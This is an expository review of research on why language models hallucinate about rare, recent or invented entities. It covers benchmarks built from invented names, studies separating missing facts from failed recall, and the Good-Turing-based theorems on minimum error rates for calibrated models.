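Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, tested a mild version of the unfamiliar-name case. They replaced generic drug names with brand names, such as ibuprofen with Advil, in multiple-choice questions from two medical exams, MedQA and MedMCQA. Two physicians removed any question that the swap had made inaccurate or ambiguous, which left 378 questions from MedQA and 348 from MedMCQA. Accuracy fell by 4% on average. Llama-3-70B, one of the strongest open models at the time, fell from 76.6% to 69.7%.

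When asked directly, the larger models matched brand names to generic names correctly more than 97% of the time, but they still lost accuracy when a medical question used the brand name.

Gallifant and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised exam questions. They searched Dolma, a public collection of training text, and found overlapping passages for 99% of MedQA's test questions and 34% of MedMCQA's. But switching from generic to brand names lowered accuracy more on MedMCQA. Memorisation could explain this if models recognise memorised questions despite the new names, but it could equally explain the opposite result, because rewording might lower accuracy most on memorised questions. A simpler possible explanation is that brand names are rarer than generic names in public training text, as the researchers found, so a model may recall less about a drug when given its brand name.

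Drug names also contain clues to their meaning. The ending "-cillin" marks a penicillin-type antibiotic, and many such endings follow an international standard. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) attached real endings to meaningless stems to make fictitious drugs such as "dimicillin", then asked ten models questions such as whether the drug was effective for a given condition. The models accepted these names as real drugs more often than they accepted complete nonsense words such as "dimiglimto". In a multiple-choice version, larger models were more likely than smaller ones to choose the definition implied by the ending, even though "non-existent drug" was one of the options.

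A model can reasonably guess the likely class of "dimicillin" from its ending, but it makes an error if it presents that guess as knowledge of an actual medicine. Mallen and colleagues found that models similarly guessed a place's country from the sound of its name.

Mo and colleagues then tested 653 real drugs, replacing the stem, the ending or both with nonsense and measuring how much the answers changed. Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026) summarises the results for the seven-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, the institute's own open model. For 51% to 59% of the drugs, depending on the question format, the model responded to the real name much as it did to a made-up one. For another 12% to 18% it relied mainly on the ending, and it did so more for drugs that were rarer in the training text.

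### Events after the training cutoff

A model's *cutoff* is the date after which it has no training text. Developers do not always publish this date, and a published one may not match the data exactly. *LLMLagBench* (2025) estimates the cutoff by testing a model on 1,713 questions about news events of the past five years and looking for the date at which accuracy drops. The researchers rejected most of the 8,400 candidate questions they generated, partly because a model could answer some, such as those about regularly scheduled events, without having read the news.

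Models can also misjudge which dated facts they know. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) tests GPT-5 and three other models on dated facts and separately asks them whether they know each one. Comparing the results can show when a model claims to know a fact it doesn't, or denies knowing one it does.

Some questions about recent events contain an unfamiliar name or a late date that the model can react to. *SEAT* (2025) prints three such exchanges. When asked what role Rosen Zhelyazkov took on in January 2025, the model replied that it could find no information about this. It also abstained on a meeting that Steve Witkoff held in Moscow in April 2025, although it had information about him as a property developer. These are good responses, apart from the suggestion that the user might have the facts wrong. Three examples are too few to show how often models respond this way.

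Other questions contain no such warning. A question about the host of the most recent Summer Olympics looks the same before and after a new Games. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested OLMo 2 models on 18 such recurring facts. Base models, which have had no training in how to respond to users, named a real but outdated answer for 81% of prompts and the latest one before their cutoff for 4%. They confabulated on the other 15% and never abstained. Models fine-tuned on example responses abstained on 54% of prompts and confabulated on 5%. Giving an outdated answer differs from inventing details about an unknown entity, because the answer was once true and the newer fact generally fell within the period the training text covered.

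A third kind of failure occurred in January 2026, after the United States captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours after the raid, *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen", and Perplexity suggested that such claims probably came from misinformation. Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* says that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make the error. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT answered the same question correctly two days later, after searching the web. Its developers had almost certainly not retrained the model in the meantime, so it probably made the first error because it hadn't searched. As CJR points out, a confident denial can persuade users that someone has deceived them. They might then be less likely to check the news than if the chatbot had said it didn't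 know.

### How PhantomBench invents concepts

Invented concepts are easier to test than recent events, since any specific information a model gives about them is false. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tests 21 models on the largest collection of non-existent concepts, 62,411 in total. These include 36,901 terms, mostly medical, scientific and legal, and 25,510 entities, mostly events.

The researchers made terms in two steps. They first blended parts of real words, such as "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule". They then replaced half the words of an existing term with real or blended ones, turning "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". They made entities by taking a phrase that recurs in real names, such as "Battle for", and attaching a less common element from the same category, such as "Wagner".

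Next they searched for each result, using four capitalization patterns, in a version of Dolma with more than 2.3 trillion tokens, and discarded any name that appeared even once. Two people rated a sample for plausibility and specificity. The invented terms were statistically indistinguishable from rare real ones, but the invented entities were less specific, averaging 2.6 out of 5 compared with 3.6 for the real ones.

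This search can establish that a phrase is absent from Dolma, but not that nothing corresponds to it. Of the tested models, only OLMo-7B was trained on that version of Dolma, which ends in 2023. A new phrase can also have a sensible meaning. For example, one of the invented terms is "levamisole dermatitis", and levamisole is a real drug that can cause skin reactions. A model that explains the phrase as skin inflammation caused by levamisole has arguably answered well, but the benchmark would probably count this as an error.

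Other researchers have also found that invented names are not always new. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) checked its synthetic entities against the Pile, the only text its test models had trained on. The median synthetic name occurred there zero to two times and the median real name 112 to 1,989 times, depending on the type of fact.

### Prompts that presume existence

Jung and Gonen wrote some prompts that ask whether a concept exists and others that assume it does by asking what it means, when it began or where it happened. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each response was an abstention. PhantomBench's hallucination rate is the share of responses that were not abstentions. The table gives this rate for some of the models on a subset of 1,200 invented entities.

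| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 8% | 1% | 4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4% | 16% | 12% | 19% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48% | 86% | 77% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low effort | 5% | 62% | 56% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22% | 34% | 37% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 29% | 33% | 36% |

GPT-OSS 20B accepted only 5% of the invented entities when asked whether they existed, but treated 80% of them as real when asked where they were. A user who believes in a non-existent event will usually ask a question like the second, which assumes the event is real. Llama 3.1 8B showed the opposite pattern, doing better when asked for a date or place than when asked about existence. Gemini 2.5 Pro treated entities as real at a similar rate whichever way it was asked, but it accepted 3% of invented terms when asked whether they existed and 35% when asked what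 they meant.

Larger models were sometimes worse. When asked where an invented entity was, Llama 3 gave a location 4% of the time with 8 billion parameters and 36% with 70 billion. Qwen 3 improved with size up to 14 billion parameters, but its rate on this prompt then rose from 16% to 43% at 32 billion. Specialist training had mixed effects. MedGemma had a lower average rate on medical terms than its general base model (47% against 90%), while the legal model SaulLM had a higher rate on legal terms than its general counterpart (90% against 64%).

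More reasoning seemed to help GPT-OSS 20B, whose rate on the place prompt for entities fell from 80% at low effort to 68% at medium effort. However, the medium-effort rate covers only the attempts that reached a final answer before the length limit, which was about half of them. If the unfinished attempts would have gone differently, the true effect could be larger, smaller or absent.

Jung and Gonen also found false information in 11 of the 64 abstentions they read. In one response about the invented "Delta Air train crash", Qwen 3 8B expressed doubt that the crash was a known event, then gave a false account of a Delta plane being grounded in 2017 because of a train derailment.

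### The effect of how testers invent names

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses two sets of non-existent entities. For the first, the researchers mixed words from real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, then checked that the results were not in the databases the real names came from. For the second, language models made up names for businesses, events and products, and the researchers used a web search to exclude any that existed. The table shows how often five models accepted the names as real, and how often they abstained on a separate set of questions that Wikipedia can answer.

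| | Accepted recombined names | Accepted made-up names | Abstained on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11% | 2% | 57% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 48% | 11% | 16% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 60% | 13% | 57% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 61% | 21% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 19% | 4% |

Every model accepted recombined names about three to five times as often as made-up ones. The two sets also cover different subjects, so the construction method may not explain the whole gap. But an obscure Latin species name with two familiar parts is more convincing than an invented café. A tester could make the same model look reliable or unreliable by choosing which set to use.

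A model can score well on invented names by abstaining often on all questions, though frequent abstention doesn't guarantee a good score. Llama 3.1 405B rarely accepted invented names, but it also abstained on more than half of the questions it should have been able to answer (last column). Claude 3 Sonnet abstained on just as many answerable questions and still accepted 60% of the recombined names.

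### Invented concepts as a stand-in for rare ones

Rare entities are difficult to test because their reference answers are often incomplete or wrong. Invented concepts need no reference answers, so Jung and Gonen propose using them as a proxy for rare ones. They compared how often models abstained on invented concepts, rare real concepts (at most 15 appearances in the Dolma corpus) and common ones (at least 500). They tested eight models on two sets of concepts, terms and entities, with four types of prompt, which gave 64 settings. Across these settings, abstention on invented concepts had a correlation of 0.755 with abstention on rare concepts and 0.322 with abstention on common ones.

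Squaring these correlations shows that the two rates share 57% of their variation for rare concepts and 10% for common ones. For most models, abstentions on rare and invented concepts also expressed uncertainty, asked for context or suggested a typing error at similar rates. This is decent evidence that a model that answers too readily about invented concepts will also answer readily about rare ones, though it is weaker than 64 separate observations would be, because the same eight models appear repeatedly. The correlation with common concepts may be weaker partly because many models seldom abstained on them, which left little variation to correlate.

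Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) found in *HALLUHARD* that models were more likely to abstain on questions about invented items and had more trouble with obscure real ones. Alongside their main benchmark of long conversations, they ran a controlled experiment with 350 short questions. In art and research, they asked the same questions about both kinds of item. The real ones included works by lesser-known artists and papers with fewer than 50 citations. One question was about "Surface 6", a real work by Abir Karmakar, and another was about "Fragments of the Lost Meridian", by an artist who does not exist.

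Fan and colleagues suggest that the training text contains no consistent trace of an invented item but a few traces of an obscure one. Those few can make the obscure name seem familiar without supplying the answer, and the model tends to guess because a guess could be correct. The experiment did not test this explanation directly. The invented names may also have been easy to spot, as the made-up names in HalluLens were. More reasoning made GPT-5.2 abstain more, especially on obscure items, but made DeepSeek's model abstain less.

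The two findings are compatible because a correlation ignores differences in level. Suppose a model's abstention rate is always 20 percentage points lower on rare concepts than on invented ones, for example 70% against 90% in one setting and 10% against 30% in another. The correlation is then 1, but the rate for invented concepts overestimates the rate for rare ones by 20 points every time. A high correlation therefore supports using invented concepts to rank models by their readiness to answer, but estimating how often they abstain on rare entities requires questions about rare entities.

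Even an accurate abstention rate is not enough to calculate the rate of false answers, which also depends on *c*, the share of attempted answers that are correct. For invented concepts *c* is zero, because every attempt is false. For rare concepts *c* could be 20% or 80%, and testing a model on invented ones doesn't show which. If a model abstains on 40% of the questions in both groups, it answers 60% of the questions about invented concepts falsely, but only 12% of those about rare concepts if *c* is 80%.

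Invented names work well for testing whether a model will supply details about something it has no information about, and whether it is more likely to do so when the question presumes that the thing exists. Testers can generate new names for each test, so models cannot have memorised the right responses. But a model that abstains on everything gets a perfect score on such a test, so Jung and Gonen also tested common concepts. The models that abstained most on invented concepts tended to abstain more on common ones too.

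Testing with invented events also cannot show whether a model would deny a real event it has not heard of. PhantomBench's judging instructions count pointing out a problem with the question as an abstention, so ChatGPT's reply about Maduro, "That didn't happen", would have counted as a success if the event had been invented.

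## Whether the fact is missing or the model fails to recall it

When a model gives a false answer about a rare entity, it may never have stored the fact, either because too few training documents mentioned it or because the model is too small to hold so many facts. Or it may have stored the fact but failed to produce it when asked an ordinary question. Storing a fact is called *encoding*, and producing it on request is called *recall*. Fixing a missing fact requires a larger model or more training text, whereas further training or more time to reason might fix a failure of recall.

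### Evidence that small models run out of room

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, argues that model size limits how many facts a model can store. Many facts cannot be worked out from others. If we know only that a university opened between 1500 and 2025, specifying the year takes about 9 bits, because there are about 500 possibilities. In experiments that Li cites, models stored roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At 2 bits each, a billion parameters could hold at most about 220 million such dates, and far fewer in practice, because they also have to store names, grammar and skills.

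Li assembled 1,400 questions in seven tiers of increasing obscurity. Many are about when an institution opened or what a particular computer scientist works on. Li set the boundaries between tiers using six reference models of increasing size. A question belongs in tier 3, for example, if a model with 32 billion parameters answers it correctly and one with 7.6 billion does not. Tier 7 holds the questions that all six models got wrong.

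After removing 89 ambiguous or faulty questions, Li compared 93 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. The relation was log-linear:

accuracy = 0.159 × log₁₀(number of parameters) + a constant

Each tenfold increase in size therefore adds about 16 percentage points. In this fit, size accounts for 91% of the variation in accuracy between models (R² = 0.91). Size mattered most in the middle tiers. A tenfold increase added about 30 points in tier 4 but only 7 in tier 1, where most models already did well, and 2 in tier 7, where nearly all did badly.

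Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, although their scores on science and reasoning tests rose quickly. In *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) reanalysed the first version of the work. This result held up in every check they ran, but Li's estimates of the size of closed models did not. Two corrections cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 from about 10 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion, and Li now reports wide ranges instead.

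Larger models may be more accurate because they store more facts or because they are better at recalling the facts they have stored, so a correlation between size and accuracy doesn't establish that small models lack the facts. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters to produce each token. Among 41 of these, the total number of parameters explained 67% of the variation in accuracy, and the number used per token explained 41%. This favours the storage explanation, because if size helped mainly by providing more computation per token, the number used per token should have been the better predictor.

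But part of the relation comes from the test's design. Li sorted questions by the size of model that could answer them and dropped the roughly 15% that a smaller reference model answered correctly and a larger one did not. The scoring also counts a refusal as ignorance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. But the newer model declined to answer 85% of tier 5 questions, compared with 15% for the older one, so most of the drop probably reflects caution rather than lost knowledge.

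### Testing for encoding and recall separately

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to measure encoding directly. Empty shelves stand for missing facts, and lost keys for failures of recall. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions about each. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. The ten questions are:

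- Two encoding tests. The model sees the article's text up to the point where Paterson's name appears, and either continues the sentence or answers a question about the bassist.
- Four knowledge questions without the passage. Two direct questions ask for the bassist, one in the article's wording and one in everyday language. Two reverse questions ask for the band.
- Multiple-choice versions of those four questions.

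Each of 13 models answered every question eight times, with and without reasoning. A model passes a question if more than half of its gradable answers are correct. It *encodes* a fact if it passes at least one of the two encoding tests without reasoning, and *knows* the fact if it passes all four knowledge questions. Combining these results gives five profiles, and the table shows the share of facts in each.

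| Profile | Test results | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | Neither encoded nor known | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% | 85.2% |
| Recall failure | Encoded, but not known even with reasoning | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% | 13.0% |
| Direct recall | Encoded, and known without reasoning | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
| Recall with thinking | Encoded, but known only with reasoning | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
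| Inference without encoding | Not encoded, but known with reasoning | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

For Gemini 3 Pro, recall failures outnumber encoding failures by about seven to one. For the smallest Gemma model, most facts are simply missing.

Larger Gemma models were much better at recalling the facts they had encoded. They failed to recall 41% of them at 27 billion parameters, compared with 91% at 1 billion. Calderon and colleagues nevertheless conclude that scale improves encoding more than recall, partly because recall failures rose from 13% of all facts to about 32% as the models grew. That share rose because larger models encode more facts, and so have more that they can fail to recall. Since both encoding and recall improved with scale, Li's accuracy figures probably reflect both.

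### Popular and rare facts

Calderon and colleagues then compared facts from the most-read fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the least-read fifth. These are the results for Gemini 3 Pro:

| | Popular | Rare | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5.0 |
| Encoded facts recalled without reasoning | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21.3 |
| Encoded facts recalled with reasoning available | 95.9% | 83.4% | 12.5 |

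Multiplying the first two rows shows that the model directly recalled about 84% of all popular facts and 60% of all rare ones. The figure for rare facts would have risen to 63% if the model had encoded them as often as popular ones, and to 80% if it had instead recalled the rare facts it had encoded as reliably as the popular ones. On these measures, failed recall accounts for most of the difference.

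The definitions exaggerate the gap between encoding and recall, because a fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tests, but counts as known only if it passes four out of four. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each test would appear to encode 99% of facts and know only 66%, even if passages and short questions were equally easy. The real tests are not independent, and the different thresholds cannot explain the whole gap, since GPT-5 failed 17% of encoded facts on the direct questions alone.

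A passage of 100 words or so may also allow a model to guess a fact it never stored. The researchers tried to exclude guessable answers, but they had no set of facts known to be absent from training to measure how often guesses succeed. If a model guesses correctly in a share *g* of the passages whose fact it lacks, then

share actually stored = (measured share − *g*) / (1 − *g*)

If the guess rate *g* were 50%, Gemini 3 Pro would have stored 99% of popular facts and 89% of rare ones. It would recall 85% and 67% of those stored facts, so recall would still explain most of the gap between popular and rare facts. If *g* were 80%, the model would have stored 97.5% and 72.5% and would recall 86% and 83% of those, so missing facts would explain most of the gap. A guess rate that high seems unlikely because the smallest Gemma model passed the encoding tests on only 14% of facts, although a frontier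 model can guess better.

The choice of facts is a more serious limit. Developers probably give Wikipedia priority in training, and the researchers discarded any fact for which a web search did not lead to a single clear answer. Even the subjects of the least-read fifth of these pages are much better documented than a village choir without a website. The 94.5% is good evidence about obscure Wikipedia subjects but weak evidence about entities that only one or two web pages mention.

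### Reversed questions

A model may be able to say that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, but fail to answer "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" Berglund and colleagues documented this pattern, known as the *reversal curse*, in models trained on statements of the form "A is B". In WikiProfile, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when the question followed the order of the article and 74% when it reversed the order. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the only one of the 13 models that did not do worse on reversed questions.

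With multiple-choice answers, the disadvantage disappeared, and nine models did better on the reversed questions. Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that models learn the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one. A simpler explanation may be that once "Oasis" appears among the options, the model can start from the band and recall the club, which is the direction it learned. The result suggests that a model can fail a question about a fact it has stored, but it doesn't prove that the model stored a link from the club to the band. Reasoning cut GPT-5's gap from 9 points to 2.

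### Why reasoning helps when there is nothing to work out

The WikiProfile questions require a single fact, not a chain of deductions. Yet in models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known. It recovered no more than about 20% of those that weren't encoded, as we would expect if it mostly helps recall.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three models whose reasoning can be switched on and off. They sampled up to 100 answers to each of 2,000 short questions and counted the questions with at least one correct answer. Reasoning raised that count in every model and nearly doubled it for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions.

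Part of the benefit of reasoning comes from extra computation alone. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on single answers rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, a set of simple template questions. Writing the sentence once helped less. Since the filler contains no facts, the extra correct answers, apart from lucky guesses, must have come from information already in the model.

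The rest comes from recalling related facts. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model without reasoning wrongly named Jitari Malla. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and reached the correct answer, Birendra. The researchers extracted the facts from this reasoning, removed any statement that revealed the answer, and gave the model the remaining facts with reasoning switched off. It again answered correctly. When given meaningless filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

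Reasoning can also introduce errors. On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of reasoning traces whose stated facts were all correct led to a correct answer, compared with 32.2% of those containing at least one false fact. Hard questions inflate this difference because they produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared traces for the same question. The problem may be worse for rare entities, because the related facts a model would use to reach the answer are often rare too.

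### Hints and further training

A partial hint can also bring out a stored fact. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let them finish it. For answers of two or more tokens, the hint corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors, while a random token lowered accuracy. The first few letters of a name make it easier to guess, so a corrected error doesn't prove that the model had stored the answer. But the models could also answer most of these questions correctly by reasoning without the hint, which is stronger evidence that they had stored the answers.

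Training can improve recall without adding the facts being tested. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, used reinforcement learning to reward models for correct short answers, after removing any test question about a fact in the training set. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 30% to 46% on Natural Questions and from 24% to 31% on PopQA. Before this training, the models could usually produce the newly correct answers at least once in 256 attempts, so the training had mostly made unlikely correct answers the most likely ones.

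*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) likewise found that, by default, reasoning models recall facts less well than they can, and that reinforcement learning helps. Other training can damage recall. In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), fine-tuning a model on one subject cut its TriviaQA score from 65% to 44%, while its scores on two multiple-choice tests held steady. The multiple-choice tests use different questions from TriviaQA, so the comparison alone doesn't show that the model kept the facts it could no longer produce.

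### The most obscure facts

These methods seem to stop working for the rarest facts. Yang and colleagues' reinforcement learning brought no gain on SimpleQA, where Llama 3.1 8B started at 5.4%. Li compared 30 models with and without reasoning and found an average improvement of 2.3 points, with the largest gains in tiers 3 and 4 and none in tier 7. If the models had stored the tier 7 facts, reasoning should have helped them recall some.

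Larger models store rarer facts. Reasoning raised the score of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, from 16.5% to 46.4% on tier 6. Fewer refusals and some lucky guesses may have contributed, but a gain that large suggests the model had stored many very obscure facts it could not recall directly. Small models benefit less from reasoning. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested models on 1,094 questions about little-known facts with more than one documented answer. Reasoning raised scores for complete answers by 0.7 to 4.4 points in Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters, but slightly lowered them in the versions with 2 and 4 billion.

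This evidence suggests that frontier models have stored most facts from little-read Wikipedia pages but often fail to recall them, while small models lack many of those facts. When the entity has almost no presence on the web, errors by models of any size are more likely to come from missing facts.

### What each explanation implies, and how to separate them

If rare facts are missing from a model, developers need larger models or more documents stating them. Li's results imply that this is expensive, since a tenfold increase in size adds only about 16 points. More reasoning would not help and could produce a more elaborate confabulation. A model missing a fact would have to look it up or abstain.

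If recall is the problem, developers can improve an existing model by training it to retrieve what it has stored, or by giving it more time to reason. For this reason, Calderon and Yona (2026), in *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, a summary of the WikiProfile work, expect future gains to come less from scaling up models and data. But reasoning takes time and computation, and a model has no reliable way to tell which questions need it. If a model is set to answer quickly to save money, it may give false answers to questions about rare entities that it would answer correctly with reasoning.

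Researchers could separate the explanations by controlling a model's training text. They could invent several thousand facts, insert some into the text once and others 10, 100 or 1,000 times, and leave the rest out. They would then train models of several sizes on that text and give each model WikiProfile's encoding tests and short questions, with and without reasoning. Results on the omitted facts would show how often a model can guess the end of a passage.

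If a model failed to store the rare facts, it would complete passages about them no more often than passages about the omitted facts, and reasoning would make little difference. If it stored them but could not recall them, it would complete the passages but fail to answer the short questions correctly, and reasoning would recover some answers. The researchers could also repeat some facts in identical sentences and others in varied wording, to test whether recall depends on the number of mentions or on their variety.

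Such an experiment would be expensive at frontier scale. A cheaper one would apply the WikiProfile tests to the subjects in Li's tiers 6 and 7, using passages from the web pages that mention them. If a model completed those passages but missed Li's questions, it would have a recall problem even with these subjects, provided it did much worse on similar passages published after its training cutoff.

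## What facts seen only once imply about unavoidable error

Improving a model's recall cannot help with facts that never appeared in its training text. Developers cannot list these missing facts, but they can estimate how often such facts come up by counting the facts that appear exactly once in the text. Alan Turing devised this method, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) uses it to prove that, under certain conditions, a language model must produce false statements at a minimum rate.

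### Estimating how much a sample has missed

Suppose a birdwatcher records ten birds: four sparrows, three robins, a wren, a heron and a kestrel. The *Good-Turing estimate* of the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is the number of *singletons*, species seen exactly once, divided by the number of birds recorded. The wren, heron and kestrel are singletons, so the estimate is 0.3.

This works because, when the sightings are independent, each of the ten records is equally likely to have come last. The last bird would have been new only if it were the wren, the heron or the kestrel, since sparrows and robins appear more than once. That is three cases out of ten, and this share is a good estimate of the chance that the next bird will be new. This chance is called the *missing mass*.

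The same calculation works for text. In a sample of 1,000,000 statements of which 200,000 are singletons, the missing mass is about 200,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.2, so about a fifth of further statements from the same source would express facts absent from the first million. If the statements are independent, a bound that Kalai and Vempala use puts the true value within 0.006 of the estimate with 99% probability. For a sample of ten birds, the same bound is too wide to exclude any possible value.

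The denominator is the number of statements, not the number of different facts. If the other 800,000 statements state 100,000 facts eight times each, two-thirds of the different facts are singletons, but the missing mass is still about 0.2. The missing mass also weights each fact by how often the source states it, so it does not measure the share of the world's facts that the text lacks.

### The theorem for calibrated models

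The theorem applies to models that are *calibrated*. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. For a model that generates text, Kalai and Vempala group all the statements that the model produces with the same probability. The model is calibrated if, in every group, that probability equals the average frequency of the statements in the source. For example, if the model gives each of 1,000 statements a probability of one in a million, those statements together should make up a thousandth of new text. A few of them may be common and the rest false, so a model can be calibrated without any information about which ones are true. *Miscalibration* is the amount of probability that would have to move between statements for the model to match those averages.

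Let *S* be the singletons' share of the training statements, *R* the ratio of true to false statements among all the plausible ones, and *n* the number of training statements. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

rate of false statements ≥ *S* − miscalibration − 3*R*/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ) / *n*)

In the example with a million statements, *S* is 0.2. If there are a million plausible falsehoods for every truth and δ is 0.01, the last two corrections are 0.0003 and 0.006. A perfectly calibrated model would therefore make false statements at least 19% of the time.

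Kalai and Vempala assume ideal conditions. Each document states at most one fact, every training statement is true, the documents are independent draws from one source, and the model writes without a prompt. The proof then has three steps:

1. By the Good-Turing estimate, a share of about *S* of new text from the source consists of statements absent from the training text.
2. A calibrated model must give unseen statements about the same total probability. Calibration does allow the model to average over a group that mixes seen and unseen statements, which could shift probability towards the seen ones. But false alternatives far outnumber truths, so almost every plausible statement is unseen and very little probability can shift.
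3. The facts are *arbitrary*, meaning that nothing in the training text makes one unseen statement more likely to be true than another. The model cannot pick out the few true ones, so nearly all the probability it gives to unseen statements falls on false ones.

No general proof could give a much higher minimum, because Kalai and Vempala also describe a calibrated model that makes false statements at a rate of at most *S*. In the example, this model would repeat a training statement 80% of the time and pick an unseen statement at random the other 20%. It would satisfy the conditions, though it would be useless as a language model.

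The bound applies separately to each type of fact. What somebody ate for lunch last Tuesday may appear in a single post, so many facts of that type are singletons. The title of an academic paper usually appears several times, in CVs, indexes and other papers' references. The theorem therefore does not explain why models invent citations. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model size as one possible cause. The theorem also sets no minimum error rate for facts that follow from a rule, such as 572 being less than 120,523.

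### Adding questions and abstentions

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* extended the theorem to the usual case where people ask a model questions, and to models that can reply that they do not know. *Nature* published a version of that work in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). Both versions also criticise how benchmarks grade abstentions.

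In the new setting, each question has one correct answer, which chance picks from a fixed list, independently of every other question. Birthdays are the standard example, with 365 possible answers. The training text sometimes gives the correct answer and sometimes "I don't know", which never counts as an error. A question is a singleton if the text answers it exactly once, and *S* is now the number of singletons divided by *n*, the number of training examples. Let *K* be the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. With 99% probability,

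error rate ≥ *S* − miscalibration − 2/*K* − (35 + 6 ln *n*) / √*n*

This version gives a much stronger bound for birthdays. Each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, so at 99% confidence the older theorem's correction, 3*R*/δ, is 0.82. That is larger than any plausible *S*, so the older bound implies nothing. The new correction, 2/*K*, is only 0.005.

However, the correction for sample size is larger than before. With *S* at 0.2 and a million examples, the correction is 0.118, so the theorem guarantees only that a calibrated model's error rate is at least about 8%. With a billion examples, the correction shrinks to 0.005 and this minimum rises to about 19%. A calibrated program that memorises every answer it sees, and guesses at random on the rest as often as the text would answer them, has an error rate of at most about 20%.

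The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* gives the full proof, which uses the model to build a classifier of answers. The classifier accepts a response if the model gives it a probability above 1/*K* and rejects it otherwise. It is tested on an equal mix of valid responses from the text and random wrong answers.

Because we assume that facts are arbitrary, nothing in the model depends on the correct answer to a question that the training text never answers. We can therefore treat that answer as if it were picked at random after training. The judge can only guess on such a question, so on average it is wrong half the time.

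The judge's mistakes then lead to false answers from the model. If the judge accepts a wrong answer, the model gives that answer a probability above 1/*K* and will sometimes produce it. If the judge rejects correct answers, calibration requires the model to give rejected responses as much total probability as the text does. Only two responses to each question are valid (the correct answer and "I don't know"), and a rejected response has a probability of at most 1/*K*, so when there are many wrong answers, almost all of that probability must go to them. Across both cases, the model's error rate is at least about twice the judge's. The judge's error rate is at least about half the missing mass, so the model's is at least about the whole missing mass, which is approximately *S*.

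This proof needs calibration at only one threshold, meaning that responses with a probability above 1/*K* must have the same total probability in the model as in the text. Ordinary training tends to produce this match because it minimises a loss that is high when the model gives real text a low probability. If the total were too high or too low, scaling all those responses' probabilities down or up would reduce the loss, so a model flexible enough to make that change should end up close to calibrated. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after its initial training and less so after reinforcement learning. This is encouraging evidence for the premise, although choosing among four letters is much simpler than generating facts.

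### Experiments that vary the share of singletons

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often facts appeared in training. They began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. Each model trained on 10,000 film facts, each a list of an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year, and then generated 10,000 new lists. As the share of singletons rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false lists rose from about 0 to about 50%. Under the theorem, a rate that far below *S* is possible only if miscalibration is large, and miscalibration did increase with the share of singletons.

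According to the theorem, a badly calibrated model could make fewer false statements even if the share of singletons stays the same. Miao and Kearns tested this by giving some training examples extra weight. In some cases, counting 312 of 5,000 statements one extra time halved the bigram models' rate of false statements.

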